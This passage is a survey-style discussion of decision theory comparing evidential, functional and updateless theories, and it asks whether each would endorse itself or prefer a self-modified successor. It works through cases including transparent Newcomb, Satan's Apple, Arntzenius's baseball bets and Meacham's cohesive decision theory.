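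Some people doubt the commitment when the payments repeat, even if the early estimate was reasonable. Suppose Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have given $10,000 every week to an agent that would have kept paying. The bargain is as good in the hundredth week as in the first when judged by the probabilities from before the toss, so an updateless agent pays forever. Many people who would pay once feel that at some point the agent should accept how the coin landed.

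One alternative is to treat the two results of the toss as parties to a bargain. Suppose the agent has $500 and Omega will visit five times. If the agent agrees to pay k times, it ends with 500 − 100k dollars after one result and 500 + 10,000k dollars after the other. An agent that maximises the product of these two amounts, a standard solution in bargaining theory, agrees to pay twice, whereas one that maximises expected value agrees to pay all five times.

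A broad prior can lead an updateless agent to refuse Omega even without repeated requests. Suppose the agent began with a 50% probability of living on Earth, where Omega would offer it the usual bargain, and a 50% probability of living in a world of lizards who reward agents for policies of updating. If the lizards' reward is above $4,950, the best policy is to refuse Omega. The agent would then refuse on Earth even with overwhelming evidence that it does not live among lizards. An EDT agent that modified itself after ruling out the lizards would ignore their reward, so its successor would pay in any later mugging.

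*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* accepts that an agent should be updateless if it only wants to maximise expected value under its prior. But it argues that updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they can be trapped by a bad prior and may fail to coordinate with others.

A defender of updateless theories can answer that a policy may require the agent to learn. Suppose that one envelope contains $100 and opening the other costs $10,000, and that a long calculation would show which is which. The best policy by the agent's prior is to do the calculation and open the envelope with the $100, or to open neither if there is no time to finish. The agent can follow this policy without revising its prior.

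This answer is less convincing when the possibilities the agent is considering are about what matters in other possible worlds. Suppose an agent assigns a 50% probability to valuing rainbows and 50% to valuing puppies, and will later find out which it values. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if it values rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if it values puppies. If only the actual world matters, making whichever it turns out to value has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95, while always making rainbows has an expected value of 50.

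Now suppose the agent cares equally about the world where it values puppies and the world where it values rainbows, whichever world it is in. Making whichever it turns out to value is still worth 95, but always making rainbows is worth 0.5 × 200 = 100. An updateless agent would therefore make rainbows even after learning that it values puppies.

Open-minded updatelessness is meant to keep the benefits of commitment without binding the agent to its first prior. In the original version, the agent still ranks policies by a prior, but revises that prior when it becomes aware of possibilities it had not considered or reaches a better view of what its prior should be. It does not revise the prior in response to ordinary observations, such as how a coin landed.

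Opponents doubt that anyone can draw this line in general. Another agent could punish any kind of revision, even one made after careful reflection, so every revision risks the loss that updateless theories aim to prevent. On this view, the agent has to choose case by case between learning and keeping its earlier commitments.

Son-of-EDT has a related weakness. An EDT agent with access to its own code might start to modify itself as soon as it exists, when it knows almost nothing. Its successor could be as badly trapped as an updateless agent with a poor prior. The agent may be safer if it must reason a good deal before concluding that it should change, since it can then use what it has learned along the way. But a long series of changes, each fitted to the agent's beliefs at the time, might produce a policy that nobody can summarise as a theory.

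### Whether FDT and updateless theories endorse themselves

An EDT agent looking for a permanent replacement would want a procedure that would not later replace itself. Updateless theories are conjectured to have this property, but nobody appears to have proved it. Finnveden's example suggests that the conjecture is false without further assumptions. If Alice already followed updateless EDT but her choice of successor was no evidence about Bob's, she would still deploy defect-bot.

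The simpler form of FDT, which chooses single actions, has a problem of its own. Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. One of them, chosen at random, is the guard and the other is the inmate, and each knows its own role. The payoffs are again 2, 0, 3 and 1, except that the guard always gets 1 more than the inmate would in the same position.

FDT computes the guard's decision from an input that includes "guard" and the inmate's from an input that includes "inmate". A function can give different outputs for different inputs, so neither output depends on the other. The guard therefore holds the inmate's choice fixed when it supposes that its own output is different, and it defects. The inmate does the same. The guard gets 2 and the inmate 1, for an average of 1.5. If both cooperated, they would get 3 and 2, for an average of 2.5.

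Adding an earlier computation to the graph as a shared cause of both outputs does not help, because FDT's formula intervenes directly on one output and cuts its connection to that computation. Before it learns its role, an FDT agent of this kind would therefore prefer a successor that cooperates in both roles.

The version of FDT that chooses whole policies does not have this problem. It considers what would happen if the policy itself were different, which would change both players' behaviour, so it chooses a policy of cooperating. Yudkowsky and Soares already preferred this version. Their claim that FDT is stable in fair problems is therefore more plausible for this version, although one example does not establish it in general.

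An EDT agent may not need to modify itself here. Suppose a guard thinks its copy will make the same choice with probability r, despite having a different role. Cooperating is then worth 1 + 2r and defecting 4 − 2r, so the guard cooperates if r is above 75%. The threshold is the same for an inmate. Before learning its role, such an agent would give up as much as 1 unit of utility to avoid becoming an FDT agent that chooses single actions.

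### Whether self-modification repairs a decision theory

Soares and Fallenstein infer from the behaviour of CDT agents that even a highly capable AI system would not, by default, correct the flaws in its decision theory, so designers cannot rely on it to do so. An agent judges possible changes by its present theory, so a flaw that makes it act badly can also make it reject the remedy. For example, a CDT agent turns down protection from retro blackmail.

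An EDT agent accepts that protection but can reject other changes. If it already knows that Omega's coin landed heads, it will design any successor to refuse Omega's request for payment on that toss. If it is certain that only damaged agents rewrite themselves, it may never build a successor. A designer who thinks an agent should pay in the first case or modify itself in the second cannot rely on EDT to make it do so.

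Some researchers are less concerned. They argue that designers who trust a system's decisions should also trust its decision about what to become, and that if designers do not trust its decisions, a poor choice of successor is only one of many things that could go wrong. On this view, theorists should study the original procedure directly and treat the choice of a successor like any other choice. The disagreement is partly about whether someone can trust an agent's everyday decisions without trusting its judgement of decision procedures. An EDT agent could choose well in every ordinary problem and still install a successor that handles muggings and blackmail according to what the agent knew when it made the change.

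## Whether failing to endorse itself counts against EDT

An EDT agent that wants to install another procedure has found something better than EDT by EDT's own standard. Some decision theorists think this is a reason to reject EDT as an account of rational choice. Their argument is:

1. In some situations, EDT recommends replacing EDT with another procedure.
2. A correct theory of rational choice would not recommend its own replacement.
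3. Therefore, EDT is not the correct theory of rational choice.

In Transparent Newcomb, an EDT agent would pay up to $979,010 in advance for a procedure that takes one box, so EDT sometimes recommends its own replacement. The dispute is whether a correct theory could do the same.

### Self-recommending rules

Brian Skyrms raised the issue in 1982. He used the word "world" for a sequence of decision problems that an agent will face. A theory is self-recommending for a world if an agent who used it to choose a theory for the whole sequence would choose that same theory. Skyrms noted that a theory might recommend itself for some worlds and a conflicting theory for others.

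Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, gives a more exact definition. A decision problem consists of the agent's current probabilities, utilities and options, and a comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem. A theory is self-recommending, given a set of probabilities and utilities, if the strategies its followers would carry out are among those it ranks highest.

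A decision theory can fail to endorse itself for reasons that do not reflect badly on it. An agent may know that a coin landed heads but expect to forget this before it can bet. EDT then ranks always betting on heads above following EDT after forgetting. Similarly, someone who now cares about other people's happiness but expects to care only about money later would rather bind her later self to her present values.

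Meacham's other example is an alcoholic who would enjoy an evening at a bar if she stayed sober. Suppose a sober evening there is worth 10, a drunken one −100 and an evening at home 0, and she thinks there is an 80% chance she would drink if she went. Going to the bar is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−100) = −78, so under EDT she should stay at home. But the strategy of going and not drinking is worth 10, so EDT ranks it above staying at home.

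Meacham sets such cases aside by considering only agents who expect to update by conditioning, keep the same utilities and almost always follow their theory. EDT still fails the test in transparent Newcomb. He takes this as a reason to look for another theory, but not as proof that EDT is wrong.

### The case for requiring self-endorsement

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use. They make the point against CDT, but it applies equally to EDT. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. Binding takes foresight and can use a lot of resources, and a theory that produced the same behaviour without it would save its followers the trouble. They count it somewhat in a theory's favour if its flaws can be identified by its own standards, but they do not think a theory that recommends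 abandoning it as soon as possible is a strong candidate for the correct one.

Yudkowsky and Soares also ask which theory a parent should hope that a daughter follows. A parent who wants her to get as much as possible out of life should hope she follows the theory whose followers get the most. If some other theory were correct, the parent would have a reason to hide decision theory textbooks from her, in case they persuaded her to adopt it. Yudkowsky and Soares think the argument about binding gets its force from this argument from results.

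Some causal decision theorists disagree. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Burgess (in a 2004 paper) and James Joyce (in conversation) hold that an agent can be rational even if its verdicts change over time. A follower of EDT could similarly say that in transparent Newcomb, the agent applies the same standard before and after it sees the million, and gets different answers because it has different evidence.

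On this view, whether a procedure is worth having is a separate question from whether the acts it produces are rational. An EDT agent that pays for a one-boxing procedure is following EDT, so it can think the purchase was rational and still think its successor acts irrationally when it leaves $1,000 behind.

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to call a decision procedure rational only if the best theory of action endorses it. But this definition assumes much of what Burgess and Joyce deny, so it is unlikely to persuade them. The argument from results does not depend on the definition, but anyone who makes it has to specify which results count.

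### Rewards for following a particular theory

Requiring a correct theory to endorse itself in every possible problem would be too strong, because a mind reader could pay $1,000,000 only to agents she predicts will follow one named theory. If she names CDT and is right 99% of the time, an EDT agent that can modify itself before she makes her prediction would expect $990,000 from installing CDT and $10,000 from keeping EDT.

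The mind reader could name any other theory instead. Joe Carlsmith makes the general point in *Can you control the past* that it can be rational to become almost anything if powerful agents reward it. If a correct theory had to endorse itself even in such cases, no theory that aims at good outcomes could be correct.

A bad theory can also endorse itself. For example, someone who always takes the option that comes first alphabetically will choose "keep this rule" over "replace this rule".

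### Which problems are fair

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the difficulty with the mind reader by considering only fair problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does. They count transparent Newcomb as fair because the predictor responds to which boxes an agent would take, not to the theory that leads it to take them. Even with this restriction, the requirement counts against EDT.

However, it is hard to say exactly which problems are fair. Yudkowsky and Soares describe someone who has a copy of a particular FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on the act, but that FDT agent always receives it, while agents that follow other theories may escape it. They suggest testing CDT on a matching problem that uses a copy of a CDT agent, but they have no general method for finding the matching problem.

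Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that FDT proponents' notion of fairness is tailored to FDT. If "depends on what the agent does" refers to evidence, an EDT agent will often do better than an FDT agent. If it refers to what would happen if the agent acted differently, causal decision theorists will say that even the standard Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on the contents of box B, which the agent cannot control.

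A defender of EDT could also define fairness more narrowly, by counting a problem as fair only if it meets all three parts of the condition for keeping EDT. EDT would then endorse itself in every fair problem where the agent will make one later choice, because no replacement is better than EDT in those problems. This definition would exclude transparent Newcomb, because the agent's policy there affects what it is likely to see.

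A critic can say that this definition was chosen to protect EDT, but Schwarz makes the same complaint about the definition that favours FDT. To use fairness against EDT, a critic needs an independent reason to count problems as fair when an agent's policy affects its observations. One possible reason is that such problems occur in ordinary life, since people decide whether to trust or threaten someone by predicting how that person will respond.

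### Schwarz's objections to FDT

The argument from results also assumes that some other theory gets better results than EDT. Schwarz questions this for FDT. Suppose that an agent can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, that the blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, and that nobody will ever blackmail the agent again. An FDT agent refuses because agents that refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is insane, since the agent is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

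He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. Among agents facing blackmail, those who pay do much better, but among all agents, those who would refuse may do better because fewer of them face blackmail. An engineer who wanted to maximize an agent's lifetime utility would care about the comparison among all agents. But even that engineer would avoid FDT in a world where someone punished agents for using it.

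Schwarz uses his Procreation case to argue that FDT can leave its followers worse off even without such a punishment. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure that having them would make his life miserable, but he would rather live miserably than not exist. He also believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, his father might have had none, and the man might not exist. FDT therefore recommends that he have children.

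Suppose that a childless life is worth 100 to him, a miserable life with children 10 and not existing 0. Let p be the probability that he would not exist if FDT recommended having no children. Under FDT, having no children has an expected value of 100(1 − p) and having them has a value of 10, so FDT recommends having them if p is above 90%. An EDT agent is already certain that it exists, so it remains childless and gets 100.

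A reader objected that if the father's choice had to match the son's, an FDT agent could never face this problem, because someone in an earlier generation would have decided against children. Schwarz replied that he did not intend the match to be perfect, and that he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in this case.

Schwarz also thinks agents can get many of FDT's advantages by caring about different things. Someone too proud to give in to blackmail will refuse to pay even if she follows CDT, and someone who cares as much about her twin's prison sentence as about her own will stay silent. If he wanted to build a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent that cares about others. The same changes in what it cares about would help an EDT agent, which could then refuse blackmail without wanting to replace its decision theory.

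His technical objections concern FDT's reliance on impossible suppositions. In ordinary mathematical reasoning, anything follows from a contradiction. If an agent reasoned this way after supposing that its decision function gives an output it does not actually give, it could conclude that box B is both full and empty. FDT still lacks a different way to reason about such suppositions, so nobody can check in general whether it gets better results than EDT or endorses itself.

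### The Binding Principle

Another defence of EDT is that the fault lies in the agent's situation. The philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne suggested in 2004 that some problems put rational agents at a disadvantage because those agents cannot bind themselves. Meacham turns their suggestion into the Binding Principle: a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

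One of their examples is Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. A piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. But if she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden and lose 10.

Suppose Eve believes her choice about each piece neither affects her other choices nor gives evidence about them. Accepting the first piece then adds 1/2 to her total whatever she does about the rest, because one piece can't change whether she takes finitely or infinitely many. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so she accepts them all and ends with 1 − 10 = −9. Refusing every piece would have left her with 0.

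Eve makes this series of choices whether she follows EDT or CDT. If she could bind herself to stop after 100 pieces, she would keep almost the whole apple and stay in Eden. So EDT fails to endorse itself here even though the example involves no predictor. The earlier argument that EDT endorses itself over several choices does not apply, because it works backwards from the last choice and Satan's Apple has no last choice.

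If the Binding Principle is correct, neither Satan's Apple nor transparent Newcomb counts against EDT. Meacham treats binding as an extra option that gives the agent the outcome of whichever strategy it selects. An EDT agent with this option would commit to taking one box before seeing what the boxes contain, and would have no reason to prefer another theory.

CDT would still have trouble with the standard Newcomb's problem if the predictor acted before the agent was born. No commitment could then affect the prediction, so even a CDT agent able to bind itself would take both boxes and expect $1,000. An EDT agent would take one box. EDT has a similar problem if the agent comes into existence already knowing what is in the boxes, because it will always take both. But Meacham argues that this case is different, since an EDT agent that has always known box B was empty never expected to get rich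 by taking one box.

Despite these advantages for EDT, Meacham rejects the principle because an agent that can bind itself has more options and so faces a different decision problem. Doing well in that problem would not make the agent's choice in the present one any better.

He compares the principle to a defence of CDT in Death in Damascus. A man knows that Death has predicted which of two cities he will be in tomorrow and will be waiting for him there. If he follows CDT, as soon as he decides on one city, he has a reason to prefer the other. Some defenders of CDT point out that the instability disappears if the man can leave the choice to a random device. But if Death cannot predict the device, the man has a 50% chance of survival, so he faces a different problem.

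Meacham accepts a weaker principle, that a bad result does not count against a theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. The principle does not apply to EDT's bad results, because some theories do avoid them.

### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham's own example of such a theory is cohesive decision theory, which tells an agent to do what it would have bound itself to do at the outset. In its evidential form, it selects the comprehensive strategy s with the highest value of

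V_C(s) = Σ_w P_I(w | s) · U_I(w)

where P_I gives the agent's initial probabilities, U_I gives its initial utilities and w ranges over possible worlds. The agent then performs whatever act this strategy assigns to its present decision problem. In transparent Newcomb, it takes one box even after seeing the million.

The formula closely resembles the one for updateless EDT. As with an updateless policy, the agent can still use what it has learned, because a strategy can assign different acts to decision problems with different current probabilities. The agent only has to work out what the best plan would have been. It does not need to have made that plan, and it needs no unusual willpower.

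The theory depends on what counts as the outset. An agent's first probabilities might be an accident of how its life began, so Meacham prefers to use the probabilities the agent should have if it had no evidence, or those of an ideal agent in its position. In another version of the theory, the agent uses its current utilities and averages over the initial probabilities it now believes it might have had.

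Some people object to cohesive decision theory because they think an agent should do what seems reasonable now, not what seemed reasonable at the start. Meacham replies that this begs the question if "reasonable" means whatever maximises expected utility by the agent's current probabilities. If it means whatever cohesive decision theory recommends, an agent who follows the theory is already doing what is reasonable now.

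But cohesive decision theory also has odd results. It tells the alcoholic to go to the bar, because going and staying sober is the best strategy, even though she expects to drink there. Meacham thinks cohesive theories are self-recommending where they should be, but he is cautious because his definition assumes a theory whose advice depends only on the agent's current probabilities, utilities and options. Finnveden's case of Alice, who would deploy defect-bot even if she already followed updateless EDT, is another reason for caution.

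Cohesive decision theory shows that the bad results are avoidable, which is enough to answer the Binding Principle. It does not show that avoiding them is worth the drawbacks. Someone who finds it absurd to leave a visible $1,000 behind may prefer a theory that sometimes recommends its own replacement.

### Paying to avoid free information

Yudkowsky and Soares make the related objection that EDT can lead an agent to pay to avoid free information, as in Optional Newcomb. They find this alarming because they think an agent can ignore any information it expects to mislead it.

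Free information normally cannot make an agent worse off in expectation. Suppose that it will learn one of several facts i, and that its choice of act is no evidence about which one. Then

Σᵢ P(i) · maxₐ E(U | i, a) ≥ maxₐ Σᵢ P(i) · E(U | i, a)

The left side is the value of learning the fact before choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing without it. An informed agent can always do what it would have done without the information, and sometimes can do better. But in Newcomb's problem, the act is evidence about what is in box B. An EDT agent therefore values an uninformed choice using P(i | a) instead of P(i), so the inequality no longer guarantees that information helps.

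Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, uses this feature to argue that EDT is irrational. In his version of Newcomb's problem, box A holds $1, box B holds $10 or nothing, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. Mary, an EDT agent, values taking only box B at $9 and taking both boxes at $2. She types her choice into a computer and sees what is in the boxes before the computer carries it out. If she sees $10 in box B, she values taking both boxes at $11 and taking only box B at $10. If box B is empty, the values are $1 and $0. She therefore knows in advance that she will value taking both boxes more highly whatever she sees.

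Arntzenius thinks that a rational agent should not expect new evidence to change its preferences in a predictable direction. Under his principle of Weak Desire Reflection, the value an agent now gives an act should equal the average value it expects to give that act after learning more. He supports this by imagining a friend who shares the agent's aims and initial beliefs but has more information. The agent should follow this friend's advice, and its better-informed future self is in the same position as the friend.

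Whether Mary violates the principle depends on how she calculates the average. If she thinks she is equally likely to choose either option, she has a 50% chance of seeing $10. The average later values are then $5 for taking one box and $6 for taking both, compared with $9 and $2 now.

A defender of EDT can reply that what Mary expects to see should depend on the act she is evaluating. If she takes only box B, she has a 90% chance of seeing $10, so the average later value is 0.9 × 10 = $9. If she takes both boxes, the average is 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = $2. These averages match her present values for the two acts. Arntzenius's principle uses the same probabilities of seeing $10 for both acts, as a causal decision theorist would but an evidential one would not.

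In Optional Newcomb, the agent pays for ignorance only because it cannot commit itself to one-boxing. The objection that EDT pays for ignorance therefore partly restates the objection that EDT fails to endorse itself, and it should not count as wholly separate.

### Arntzenius's baseball bets

Defenders of EDT often point out that one-boxers end up richer than two-boxers. Arntzenius replies with a case in which EDT agents end up poorer than CDT agents. Mary must bet on one team in each of a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and the Yankees win 90% of the games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before she places each bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win it.

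If Mary hears that she will win, a bet on the Yankees is worth $1 and a bet on the Red Sox is worth $2. If she hears that she will lose, the values are −$2 and −$1. An EDT agent therefore bets on the Red Sox every time. The table shows how often each announcement comes and what the bet then pays:

| Announcement | Always bets on the Yankees | Always bets on the Red Sox |
|---|---|---|
| "You will win" | 90% of bets, +$1 | 10% of bets, +$2 |
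| "You will lose" | 10% of bets, −$2 | 90% of bets, −$1 |
| Average | +$0.70 | −$0.70 |

Meacham calculates that over ten games, a Yankees bettor can expect to gain $7 and a Red Sox bettor can expect to lose $7. Before each announcement, an EDT agent would pay up to $1.40 either to commit to betting on the Yankees or to avoid hearing the announcement. Part 1 of the condition for keeping EDT fails, because the agent's policy affects which announcement it is likely to hear.

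A CDT agent treats the result of the game as fixed and bets on the Yankees. Arntzenius assumes that this agent has no prior opinion about which bet it will place. If the agent already knew it would bet on the Yankees, it could conclude that the Yankees would win once it heard that it would win its bet.

The predictor does not have to be perfect. Suppose each announcement is correct with probability r, whichever team Mary bets on and whichever team wins. By Bayes' rule, an EDT agent still bets on the Red Sox after either announcement if r is above about 94.6%. Below that, the Yankees' record matters more than the announcement, and the agent bets on the Yankees.

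Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, argue that the example is subtly incoherent, drawing on the philosopher Michael Dummett's discussion of when someone can coherently believe that an act can cause something in the past. They also argue that Arntzenius averages the returns over the wrong population of acts.

The table shows why the choice of population matters. Among bets placed after the same announcement, those on the Red Sox always do $1 better. They do worse overall only because Red Sox bettors usually hear that they will lose. In *Why ain'cha rich? (EDC, ch.7, part 1)*, a discussion of Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Schwarz reports that for Ahmed, what an agent can foresee depends on the evidence it has when it chooses. Once Mary hears that she will win, she can foresee that the Red Sox bet will pay more.

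Schwarz thinks this reply begs the question because it judges a theory by its expected payoff given the agent's evidence and act, which is EDT's own standard. Causal decision theorists would instead compare agents who face the same facts outside their control. In Newcomb's problem, they would compare one-boxers and two-boxers who have the same amount in box B, and the two-boxers would always do better. Supporters of FDT would also compare people who see different things in the boxes.

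Such comparisons can mislead. Schwarz points out that people who fly first class are usually richer than those who fly economy, but buying a first-class ticket does not make anyone rich. He concludes that arguments about who ends up richer always beg the question, because each side must first decide which agents count as facing the same choice.

However, the baseball bets can support the argument about self-endorsement without comparing groups of bettors. Before the announcement, Mary has one set of evidence, and by EDT's own calculation, a policy of betting on the Yankees is worth $1.40 more per bet than keeping EDT. Ahmed's point about what is foreseeable does not change this calculation. If the example is coherent, it shows that EDT sometimes recommends its own replacement, but it does not show that a correct theory would never do so.

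Isaacs and Levinstein do not find the example decisive, because predictions about whether a bet will win are odd and the argument concerns only long-run results. In 2019, the philosopher Ian Wells published a case that avoids the second problem. It combines several decisions, predictions and coin tosses so that an EDT agent is certain to end up poorer than a CDT agent. Ahmed replied that the two agents do not face the same decision problem, because they have different beliefs about what they will do. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with him.

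### Paying for a better interpretation of bad news

Isaacs and Levinstein think their case of John, the prisoner who can pay to make a later light flash red, is a better objection to EDT. Their original version depends on how John should divide his belief between the two rounds. They remove most of this difficulty by adding another coin, which decides whether the light is bright in the first round and dim in the second, or the other way round. John then never has the same experience twice, and the main theories about such beliefs agree on the probabilities.

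Suppose John sees a dim red light. If his policy is not to pay, the probability that his captors will torture him is 90%. If his policy is to pay, the probability is 0.4725 / 0.545, or about 86.7%, and he expects to pay about $1.92 over the two rounds. An EDT agent therefore pays if it values avoiding torture at more than about $58.

Paying does not change how many prisoners the captors torture. A policy of paying only raises the average number of red flashes a prisoner sees from 1 to 1.09, which makes each red flash weaker evidence of torture.

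Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that warns people the day before a migraine. For an extra fee, it also sends false warnings at random, so that each warning is less worrying. An EDT agent would not pay this fee in advance, because paying would not change its chance of a migraine. But if it had just received a warning, it would be glad to learn that it had paid. John pays because paying now is evidence that he also paid in the other round.

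Several usual defences of EDT are also unavailable in this case. John's desires do not explain the correlation, so the tickle defence does not apply. There is no outside predictor whose accuracy a critic might question. The captors treat payers and non-payers alike, so an EDT agent cannot answer that it ends up better off.

Defenders of EDT could require that acts be ratifiable. This would probably stop John from paying, but Isaacs and Levinstein note that such requirements sometimes forbid every available act. Ahmed prefers to call a theory ostrich-like only if it recommends changing one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. EDT does not recommend that. Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but they think paying to weaken bad news is a flaw whatever it is called.

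Paying is harder to defend in John's case than in Optional Newcomb, where the agent pays to influence a later choice that it cares about. No later choice about anything but the light depends on John's payment. He would want to commit beforehand not to pay, so EDT fails to endorse itself here too. Someone who thinks rational agents can change their verdicts over time may accept that failure, but still has to explain why John is rational to pay when he sees the red light.
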